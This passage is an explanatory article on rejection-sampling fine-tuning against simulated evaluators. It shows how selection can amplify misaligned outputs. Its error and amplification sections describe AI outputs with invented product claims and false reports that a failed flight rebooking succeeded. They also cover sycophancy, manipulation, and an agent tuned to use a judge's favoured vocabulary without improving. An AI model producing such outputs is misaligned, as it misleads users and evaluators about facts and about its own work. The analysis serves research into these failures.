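# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning against a simulated evaluator: how it works and when it rewards misaligned outputs

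## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on a selection of its own outputs. A developer samples several responses to the same prompt, an evaluator accepts some and rejects the rest, and the model is trained to imitate the accepted ones. (RFT is also short for reinforcement fine-tuning, a different method.) The evaluator can be a person, a program that checks an answer against a known solution, or another model. A simulated evaluator is a model that stands in for the people who would judge the response in real life, such as customers, voters or chatbot users.

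Simulated evaluators are much cheaper than people. But people sometimes prefer a response for bad reasons, and an accurate simulation of them will too. For example, a sales pitch can win by promising a feature the product lacks. A misaligned output is a response that gets accepted by means the designers would reject, such as a false claim, manipulation or flattery. RFT trains the model on these outputs exactly as it trains on honest winners. Whether the model then produces more of them depends on how selection changes the mix of responses.

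### Language models, sampling and reward

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) the probability that this token comes next. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works through the case of a 32,000-token vocabulary: the model puts out 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

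π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

So for any one prompt the model is a probability distribution over all possible responses. Papers on reinforcement learning call this distribution the policy.

Sampling means drawing from the model's probability distribution over next tokens, one token at a time, and adding each token to the text used to predict the next. Two samples from the same prompt usually differ. How much they differ depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token ("greedy" decoding), so eight samples would be identical and an evaluator would have nothing to choose between. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common temperatures for rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

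Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the responses in a set of prompt-response pairs more probable. The product above is often too small to work with conveniently. If every token were equally likely, Patel's nine-word example sentence would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. Training therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and minimizes −log π(y|x) averaged over the examples. Pre-training on web text minimizes the same quantity on far more data.

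A reward is a score for a response. Some methods need finely graded rewards, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning can work with 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

### One round, for a phone case

Suppose a retailer wants a model that writes good sales pitches. One prompt describes a twelve-dollar phone case with a clear plastic back and a rubber edge. The retailer samples eight pitches for it from the model. Some list the features, some tell a story about a dropped phone, and one leads with the price. A second model, instructed to act as a shopper, reads each pitch and answers whether it would buy the case. If it accepts three, the retailer keeps those three with their prompt and discards the other five. To complete one round, the retailer repeats this for a few thousand other products, then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the kept pitches and their prompts.

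El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran very nearly this experiment, with two pitches per product instead of eight. Their prompts were descriptions of electronics from Amazon, 1,024 of them for training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 shoppers with different personas, each of whom read both pitches and named a favourite, and the pitch that most of them preferred survived. The loss, for a kept set D and model weights θ, is

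L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ log π_θ(y|x), summed over the pairs (x, y) in D

This is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss. The evaluator affects it only by determining which pairs are in D. A pitch that won 20 votes to none therefore counts the same as one that won 11 to 9, and a pitch that won because it was clear counts the same as one that won because it included a made-up waterproof rating. Rejected pitches are not in the formula.

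El and Zou's models also wrote reasoning before each pitch. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitch, but the examples kept for fine-tuning included the reasoning too, so the models trained on text that no evaluator had seen.

### The distribution that training aims at

Write a(x,y) for the probability that the evaluator accepts response y to prompt x. It is a probability and not a flat yes or no because a simulated evaluator samples its answers too, and may play a different shopper each time. The chance that the model writes y and the evaluator then accepts it is π(y|x)a(x,y). Adding this up over all possible responses gives the overall acceptance rate, Z(x) = Σ π(y|x)a(x,y). Dividing the one by the other gives the distribution of accepted responses:

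q(y|x) = π(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x)

The kept responses to a prompt are samples from q. With enough of them, the average loss for that prompt approaches −Σ q(y|x) log π_θ(y|x), the cross-entropy between q and the model, which is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Training therefore moves the model toward q. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result for graded rewards, where fine-tuning on rewarded samples fits a target proportional to the sampling probability times the reward.

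Some invented numbers for the phone case illustrate the effect. The second column is the model's propensity for each kind of pitch, meaning how often it writes that kind before training.

| Kind of pitch | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the features | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Tells a story | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Leads with the price | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The overall acceptance rate Z is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30, and each kind's share is multiplied by a/Z. The share of pitches that lead with the price doubles, from 10% to 20%. The shoppers accept only 20% of feature lists, the lowest rate of the three kinds, but feature lists still make up 40% of the kept set because they were 60% of what the model wrote. Selection can only reweight what the model already writes. If the model never writes a pitch in verse, π and q are both zero for verse,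 even if the shoppers would have accepted one.

In practice, training leaves the model well short of q, because the kept set is finite and developers pass over it a few times at most. El and Zou made a single pass and trained only a small set of added weights. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to counting puzzles, using a program to check the answers. Because the program never accepts a wrong answer, q contains only correct ones on the training puzzles. On new puzzles, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose only from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, and part of that gain may come from tidier formatting. Accuracy under greedy decoding hardly changed, going from 67.3% before training to between 65.9% and 69.6% after it, depending on the set of prompts.

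### Choices that change the kept set

"Keep the winners" leaves a good deal open, and different papers fill it in differently.

When the evaluator gives scores, the developer can keep responses above a threshold, the highest-scoring response to each prompt (best of n), or the top-scoring fraction of responses across all prompts. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a paper on coding agents, keeps attempts with a reward above 0.5, runs automatic checks on them, sends suspicious cases to a language-model judge, and excludes any the judge cannot settle. A product with eight bad pitches contributes nothing under a threshold, but best of n still keeps its least bad pitch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with five prompts and four responses each. Choosing the best response to each prompt gives rewards from 0.6 to 0.9, while choosing the top five overall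 gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

In best-of-n selection, a pitch is accepted if it beats the n − 1 others, so the target becomes n × π(y|x) × (the probability that y beats n − 1 fresh samples). That probability cannot exceed 1, so the share of any kind of pitch can grow by at most a factor of n in a round. With two pitches per product, as in El and Zou's experiment, one round can at most double a kind's share, even if the model fits its target perfectly.

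Selecting by majority vote can turn a mild preference among the shoppers into a strong one in the kept set. If each of 20 shoppers independently has a 60% chance of preferring pitch A, the majority picks A about 81% of the time (counting ties as coin flips). Shoppers played by one underlying model are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

Rejection sampling can keep one accepted response per prompt or all of them. Keeping all of them skews the kept set towards prompts where acceptance is easy. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 puzzles, about a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard, and kept all the distinct correct answers. Of the 7,961 he kept, 595 came from hard puzzles, and for five puzzles none of the sampled answers was correct. In the retailer's case, pitches for easy-to-sell products would fill the kept set, and pitches for hard-to-sell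 ones would barely appear.

The rejection-sampling baseline in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on recommendation, keeps at most one response per prompt, the first of eight samples to pass. That response is still a draw from q, so this rule changes only how much each prompt counts. With n samples, a prompt with acceptance rate Z enters the kept set with probability 1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ. For eight samples, that is 94% when Z is 0.30 and 15% when Z is 0.02. In the paper, 1,912 of 6,000 prompts, about 32%, yielded a passing response.

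It is hard to say which accepted solutions are best to train on. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes three recipes: all acceptable solutions, only the best one, or a mixture aimed at particular problems. Keeping all of them gave 60.1% accuracy on the easy and medium problems, and the targeted mixture gave 42.9% on the hard ones. A second run with a different random seed gave 55.7% and 37.0%. If repeating a recipe can lower accuracy by about five points, small differences between recipes are weak evidence that one is better.

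In iterated RFT, each round samples from the latest model. Suppose the evaluator stays the same and accepts or rejects each response on its own, and the model fits its target perfectly every round. After T rounds, the distribution is then proportional to π(y|x) × a(x,y)ᵀ, so the acceptance rate compounds while the original propensity is counted only once. In the phone-case table, the share of price-led pitches rises from 10% to 20% after one round, 33% after two and about 95% after ten. Best-of-n selection compounds differently, because each round's pitches compete with others from an already improved model.

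Measured gains from extra rounds are more modest. Chaudhry's model scored 70.1% on the test puzzles after three rounds, compared with 66.9% after one round on the same prompts. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on agents that keep reasoning while new input arrives, reports two checkpoints per round. On one of its two scores, the first round's checkpoints got 68.5 and 72.0, and their second-round counterparts got 74.5 and 70.0. The confidence intervals extend six or seven points either way, so these results don't show a clear gain.

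Each new round can either continue training the current model or restart from the original model and train it on the new kept set. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish two early versions of the method, STaR, which restarts each time, and RAFT, which continues. With a perfect fit, both would end at the same q, but in practice a model that continues also keeps any side effects of earlier rounds. The experiments in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) combined the two approaches. Each iteration took 2,048 prompts, kept the best of 32 responses to each, and trained the current model on them. Afterwards, the researchers trained the starting model on the best responses collected across iterations, with extra measures against forgetting.

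The model that generates the responses can be different from the model trained on them. *Marathoner* (2026) had a large model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks under three agent programs, then trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 successful attempts. In this case, π in the formula for q refers to the larger model. The filter selects from responses that reflect the larger model's tendencies, good and bad, and the smaller model's own tendencies matter only as a starting point for training.

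### Best-of-n without training

Best-of-n selection can also be used without fine-tuning the model. The phone-case retailer could sample eight pitches each time it needs one and publish the shopper's favourite. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for the reward models that score responses in this way, classes this as a method of using more computation at inference time, because the model that generates the responses does not change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chatbots.

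Selecting from several samples at the time of use may produce much the same immediate output as RFT. But it requires eight samples for every pitch, and its effect ends when the retailer switches it off. After RFT, a single sample reflects the evaluator's preference, even in conversations where no evaluator is present. Any misaligned habit that the evaluator rewarded also persists in those conversations.

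### Where the method comes from

The name comes from computational statistics. To sample from a complicated target distribution, statisticians draw from a simpler one and reject some draws by a rule, so that the remaining draws follow the target. In RFT, the simpler distribution is the current model, the rule is the evaluator, and the target is q.

The loop predates chatbots. Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2017 for board games, uses search to find better moves than a neural network would pick unaided, then trains the network to imitate those moves and repeats. In 2022, STaR applied a similar loop to language models that reason in words. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, STaR generated one greedy answer per problem and kept the correct ones; for difficult problems, it put the right answer in the prompt and let the model write a justification. RAFT (reward-ranked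 fine-tuning) and ReST followed in 2023, both sampling many responses and repeating the process over several rounds. El and Zou treat RFT and STaR as the same method, and Xiong and colleagues do likewise for RAFT and rejection sampling. The methods differ mostly in the choices described in the previous sections.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) applied the method to a widely used chatbot. For each prompt, the developers sampled several answers, picked the one rated highest by their reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score responses), and fine-tuned on it. This was their only method of training on human feedback until after the fourth version, when they added PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on top. They sampled answers only from the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on its highest-rated answers.

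### Where developers use it now

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the usual order of training after pre-training as supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning together with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of the model's own samples. RFT is used before, between and after these stages. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps.

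In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), rejection sampling supplies data for the first stage. For code that runs on graphics chips, the pipeline generates several candidate programs, rejects those that fail to compile or give wrong results, and keeps the fastest of the rest. This combines a threshold with best-of-n selection. The chat data are closer to the retailer's situation. GLM-5, another developer's model, writes several replies, and a reward model picks the best. GLM-5 then plays the user and writes the next turn, asking for clarification or challenging an assumption, but it doesn't judge the replies. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using a language model as the judge. The model scores the helpfulness and safety of examples that have no checkable answer, and those with low scores are removed.

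*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, trained with RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four candidate solutions per question. Filtering keeps those that reach a reward threshold and pass two further checks, which leaves about a million examples. Training then restarts from the clean pre-training checkpoint on these examples, and the second stage starts from the resulting model.

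The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, was fine-tuned after reinforcement learning. For most of this stage, it trained on all the collected attempts, right or wrong. At the end, while the learning rate was falling, it trained again on only the correct attempts.

Most of these filters check something with a right answer, such as whether a program compiles or passes its tests. A chat reply or a sales pitch has no such test, so a judge or a reward model has to predict what people would think of it. The training step is the same in both cases, and only the filter a(x,y) differs.

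### Why developers like it

The filter can make a large difference with little effort. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the large model GLM-4.6 on 1,181 examples the model had generated itself. The model averaged 0.421 across a set of agent benchmarks when rejection sampling was used to select the examples. It averaged 0.205 with the same number of unfiltered examples, which was worse than before fine-tuning.

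The method also takes little extra work to set up, because a developer who can sample from a model and run supervised fine-tuning already has nearly all the code. A simulated shopper's "yes, I'd buy that" is enough feedback, with no need for calibrated scores or pairs of good and bad answers. These low requirements are a large part of why the method suits simulated audiences, and also why developers can easily use it to train toward a target nobody has considered carefully.

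RFT is also stable, which Le Roux and colleagues explain in terms of the training objective. Making accepted responses more probable improves the objective only until the model matches their distribution. An objective that also rewards making rejected responses less probable has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Training for long on old failures can therefore ruin the model. RFT avoids this problem by leaving the failures out.

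Studies disagree about whether it gives up much performance in return. Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO and GRPO, two policy-gradient methods that also learn from rejected responses. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks, RAFT reached 52.3%, PPO 52.5% and GRPO 56.3%. In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO beat single-round RFT by 8 to 11 points. Some of the disagreement probably comes from resampling. Xiong and colleagues drew fresh responses from the current model at every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's main comparison sampled once, from the untrained model. His three-round version closed about 30% of the gap.

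RFT also wastes useful data, because most attempts at hard tasks fail and it discards them along with whatever was good in them. Slinko and colleagues instead kept a software agent's failed runs and had a critic model mark the faulty steps. The agent saw those steps as context but was not trained to reproduce them. Ordinary RFT raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, by 2.4%, while their version raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

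## The simulated evaluator and what it can judge

A simulated evaluator predicts how people would react to a response. Its prediction can be wrong, and even when it is right, people might misjudge the response.

### Five kinds of evaluator

The simplest simulated evaluator is a language model that plays a persona. It receives a character description, an instruction to answer as that character, and one or more responses. It returns a choice, or a yes or no, and the response it picks goes into the kept set. El and Zou built their 20 shoppers this way. Their appendix gives two examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona in a second set consisted of five facts (age, sex, education, income, and city or country), drawn at random with every value equally likely. El and Zou did not design either set to match the people who actually buy electronics.

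A panel of 20 shopper personas votes on the outputs, and the majority's favourite joins the set kept for fine-tuning. Voting evens out the quirks of individual personas, but it can't remove errors they share because one model is simulating them all.

A simulated user takes part in a conversation and then rates it. It receives a goal, such as changing a flight, and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. At the end, it answers a survey. The developer keeps the conversations with high ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators of this kind that played customers of an airline and a shop. The simulated user also affects the conversation it rates. For example, a customer who volunteers the order number makes the assistant's job easier.

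A reward model receives a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses for which people have said which one they like better, so that the scores r fit

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so no score is a natural cutoff, and the developer either picks a threshold or uses best-of-n selection. The reward model can also be trained on clicks, purchases or conversation length instead of explicit choices, and it then predicts what people do rather than what they say they like.

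Finally, a general model can act as a judge without playing a particular person. It receives the response, a set of criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. The developer then uses a cut-off to decide whether to keep or discard the response. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes judges that rated code from 1 to 5 and others that passed or failed contract reviews.

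A model can give very different verdicts when it plays a person and when it predicts that person's reaction. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. The models saw replies one at a time, drawn from 3,016 pairs in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The reported error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster and about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outsider. The posters themselves had accepted 50%. All eight models accepted fewer replies as outsiders.

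### Who uses them

In 2023, Irvine and colleagues described an early commercial case at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters. They trained a reward model on signals from the app's users, such as whether a user kept a conversation going. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and the app discarded those with low predicted engagement. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The app selected replies during use, without fine-tuning the chatbot, but the remaining replies could have served as a kept set for fine-tuning.

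Meta has used predicted clicks to train a model that writes advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the past performance of Facebook advertisements, then trained the writing model against it with reinforcement learning, not RFT. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher than with a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists related work, including an open model adapted to write search advertisements that attract clicks and a click evaluator trained on simulated user behaviour.

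Other companies sell the simulated people themselves, mostly for market research. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions two start-ups: Simile, which raised $100 million, and Aaru, which raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. This funding is evidence of demand for synthetic audiences, but it doesn't show that clients train models against them. A client with a simulated audience and a model that writes copy would need little else to do so.

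### Four sources of error

The evaluator often can't see the facts. El and Zou's simulated shoppers, for example, saw only the pitches. A shopper who hasn't seen the product description can't tell whether a phone case's waterproof rating is invented, and the rating makes the case more attractive. The same problem arises when an assistant uses tools. Suppose it tries to rebook a flight, the airline's system returns an error, and it tells the customer that the new ticket is on its way. A simulated customer who sees the message but not the error has good reason to rate it highly.

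Real customers have the same limitation. The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used checks whether the airline's or shop's database contains the expected changes after each conversation. People who had played the customer judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of those judgments were probably right, since the check can reject a valid alternative solution and some of the tasks contain errors. But a customer who sees only the messages cannot tell whether a change reached the database.

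A second error arises because the evaluator judges an output before its later effects are known. The shopper decides before the phone case arrives, so a rubber edge that splits after a month can't affect the decision. Advice about savings or health may take years to prove right or wrong. Chai's reward model predicted whether users would keep chatting, which is a poor measure of whether they benefited from it.

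The evaluator also shares the preferences of its model family. El and Zou warn that a simulated audience may favour pitches because they match its own style, and they cite earlier work in which models recognized and favoured their own writing. Models from different developers also have some preferences in common. Ai and colleagues took 258 chatbot conversations, inserted an advertisement at one of four positions in the answer, and asked people to compare the versions. They ran the comparison with and without a "sponsored" label on the advertisement, and collected 18,576 human judgments on six questions, such as which version read more naturally and which people preferred overall.

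People liked labelled advertisements best at the end of the answer and unlabelled ones best late in the answer but still inside it. All eight general models that judged the same pairs favoured the end when the label was present, and seven also did so without it. The researchers converted the overall preferences into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions. Unlabelled advertisements at the end scored 0.28 with people and 0.69 with Claude Opus 4.6. A panel of different models would therefore still share a strong bias.

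Finally, evaluators give high scores for surface patterns. One of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge praised the program's conventional naming, although the program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. Another program contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and the judge praised its error handling as defensive. Judges have even accepted answers with almost no content.

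Wahi also describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its pass rate with a judge of explanations. The new instructions made the agent phrase each explanation in vocabulary the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The optimizer changed only the prompt, not the model's weights, but RFT with the same judge would have kept the same sort of explanations.

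Even the order of two responses can decide the verdict. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order without changing the text, the models gave inconsistent answers in 31% of comparisons on average, and the most consistent model did so in 24%. If a developer shows each pair only once, some responses are kept because of their position.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

The most favourable result comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) used 57 surveys by a leading maker of personal-care products, each with 150 to 400 participants. Models that rate products directly on a numerical scale tend to bunch their answers too tightly. The researchers instead had the model answer in words, then converted each answer to a rating by comparing its meaning with reference statements. The simulated results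 matched the surveys closely, relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. El and Zou also found some agreement, since real people tended to prefer the sales pitches of a model trained on simulated shoppers.

The surveys compared different product concepts, though. RFT for sales pitches needs an evaluator that can rank several descriptions of the same phone case. This is a finer distinction, and an evaluator that can compare product concepts may not be able to make it.

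Peng and colleagues tested simulations of individual people. They gave a language model a person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, and asked it to act as that person's "digital twin" by answering new questions as the person would. Across 19 pre-registered studies with 1,784 different participants, they compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers.

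| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from guessing a typical answer. The hundreds of extra questions added almost no accuracy and helped only a little to tell people apart.

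For a panel, the group average matters more than any one person's response. The twins' averages differed from people's by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from polling ten random people. Polling more people would reduce that sampling error, but adding more twins mostly would not reduce theirs, because their errors are in the same direction.

Persuasion looks even harder to judge. When the models in Chen and colleagues' study played the poster, they were wrong about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. The strongest cues, length and links, made replies more persuasive to both people and models. But replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade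 people and less likely to persuade the models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of people and 24% of the models on average, though they were only 1% of the sample. Bullet points and similar formatting had about the same small effect on both.

These numbers may understate what a good simulator could do. The models had no information about the posters beyond their posts, and some replies in the "failed" group may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion.

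Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison of simulated users with people. They had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, with the same assistant they used to test 31 simulators. They scored similarity to people from 0 to 100 by averaging four measures of behaviour, one of the assistant's success rate and one of the final ratings. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and hardly ever wrote short messages. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

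The ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, gave overall scores 18% of the rating scale higher than people's, but judged task success slightly more strictly. Stronger general models were not reliably better simulators. Rewriting GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect these findings made some of its habits more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. The people were also playing assigned roles, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulators.

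Two further papers find that simulated people vary too little or in the wrong ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Their range of behaviour differed greatly from that of real users and included habits that no real user showed. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) tested how well models simulate consumers' reactions to visual marketing. The models could identify the features of an image but often missed what those features meant to consumers. Adding research findings to the prompt corrected many of the average effects, but the spread of answers stayed much too narrow.

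Simulators can improve, however, with the right training data. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of their human comparisons. They used the rest to test how well it predicted whether people would choose the first version, the second or neither. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 55.8% for unlabelled advertisements and from 40.3% to 50.5% for labelled ones. The eight larger general models scored between 44% and 50%, and a majority vote among them also did worse than the fine-tuned model.

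Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, put an equation in the prompt instead of a persona. For a court deciding between guilt and innocence, the equation amounts to

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

where strength means how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. With both exponents at 1, this is Bayes' rule. Evidence of strength 10 then moves even odds to a 91% belief in guilt. With β at 0.5, it moves them only to 76%, which describes a cautious judge. The researchers fitted the exponents to verdicts from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. With stronger models, prompts that contained the fitted equation matched the real verdicts better than persona prompts, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%. Part of that advantage may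 come from the fitting, since a persona prompt contains no information about how a judge had actually ruled.

### When the simulation is accurate

All of these improvements make the simulator more like real people, so they don't fix the failures that come from faithfully reproducing people's weaknesses. A perfectly simulated shopper would still decide without having read the product sheet and before the phone case arrives.

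In the advertising study, greater accuracy could make the evaluator worse. When advertisements were unlabelled, people preferred them inside the answer, where they can pass for part of the advice. An evaluator that matched people's overall preferences would therefore select that placement. The general models, which misjudged those preferences, would mostly have put the advertisement at the end. People's choice also depended on the question, since they favoured the advertisement at the end when asked which unlabelled one they would be more likely to click.

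A faithful simulator would also copy people's susceptibility to manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. The conversations changed what some participants believed and what they were willing to do, including with money. But the model's use of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success, and the results differed between topics and countries. A faithful simulator would therefore reward manipulation only in some settings.

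Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to play the prosecutor against simulated courts. Some trained only against courts that followed Bayes' rule, and others against a mixture that included courts with typical human biases. The second group shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average. The examples the researchers examined suggest that these prosecutors had learned fairly ordinary advocacy, such as anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence carefully. But their reward depended on how far the court moved towards conviction, whether or not the defendant was guilty.

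## When selection increases the share of misaligned outputs

Suppose 2% of the pitches a model writes for the phone case contain a false claim, such as a made-up waterproof rating. The simulated shoppers accept 60% of the false pitches and 50% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 pitches, they accept 12 of the 20 false ones and 490 of the 980 honest ones. False pitches therefore make up 12 of the 502 pitches in the kept set, or 2.4%.

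### The odds rule

Let p be the model's propensity for misaligned outputs, and let a_m and a_o be the evaluator's acceptance rates for misaligned outputs and for all others. In the kept set, misaligned outputs have the share p × a_m / Z and the others have (1 − p) × a_o / Z, where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Dividing the first by the second removes Z and leaves

odds after the round = odds before the round × a_m / a_o

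The odds are the share of misaligned outputs divided by the share of everything else, so 20 false pitches in 1,000 give odds of 20/980. One round multiplies the odds by the acceptance ratio a_m / a_o, which is 1.2 for the false pitches. The share of misaligned outputs rises if this ratio is above one and falls if it is below one.

A strict evaluator isn't necessarily safe, because only the ratio of the acceptance rates for false and honest pitches matters. Shoppers who accept 6% of false pitches and 5% of honest ones reject nearly everything, but they raise the share of false pitches as much as shoppers who accept 60% and 50%.

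In absolute terms, the share of misaligned outputs changes by p(1 − p)(a_m − a_o) / Z. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for training that maximizes a reward while penalizing distance from the original model. In that paper, the misaligned output is agreement with a user's false belief. If a model almost never agrees with such beliefs, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the share changes little in one round even if the evaluator strongly prefers agreement.

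Their formula has e^(βr) where the formula for RFT has the acceptance rate. Here r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. The exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. An accept/reject filter limits this effect because a response's probability of acceptance can't exceed 1.

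### Many rounds

If the acceptance ratio stays the same and the model fits each kept set exactly, the ratio compounds.

| Acceptance rates (misaligned, others) | Start | 1 round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50% | 2% | 2.4% | 11% | 44% |
| 50%, 60% | 2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

In the first row, false pitches exceed half of the total in the 22nd round. The early growth would be easy to miss, because a developer would have to check more than 20,000 pitches from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4% at the usual significance level.

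The ratio will often change, though, even if the evaluator doesn't. Each acceptance rate is an average over many different outputs, and selection changes the mix. Suppose 9% of pitches contain crude lies, which the shoppers accept 20% of the time, and 1% contain polished lies, which they accept 80% of the time. The rest are honest, and the shoppers accept half of them. The shoppers initially accept only 26% of all lies, so the share of pitches that contain lies falls from 10% to 4.3% after two rounds. By then most of the surviving lies are polished, so the share starts to rise in the third round and reaches 55% after ten. A developer who stopped checking after two rounds would conclude that the shoppers were filtering out lies.

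In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study what happens when such a process is repeated. A generative model produces K candidates, an evaluator tends to choose those with higher rewards, and a new model is trained on the choices. If each new model fits the choices exactly and the process repeats indefinitely, it converges on only the highest-reward outputs that the starting model already produces, in their original proportions to one another. The long-run share of misaligned outputs therefore depends on how many of those top outputs are misaligned, and the average acceptance rate at the start is a poor guide to it.

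### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, an output's chance of acceptance depends on the others in its batch. The simplest case is two samples per prompt, the number El and Zou used for their sales pitches. Let w be the probability that a misaligned output beats an honest one. The winner is misaligned if both samples are, which has probability p², or if exactly one is and it wins, which has probability 2p(1 − p)w. The new share is

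p² + 2p(1 − p)w

This is larger than p exactly when w is above 50%. With p at 2% and w at 60%, it comes to 2.4%, about the same as in the first example.

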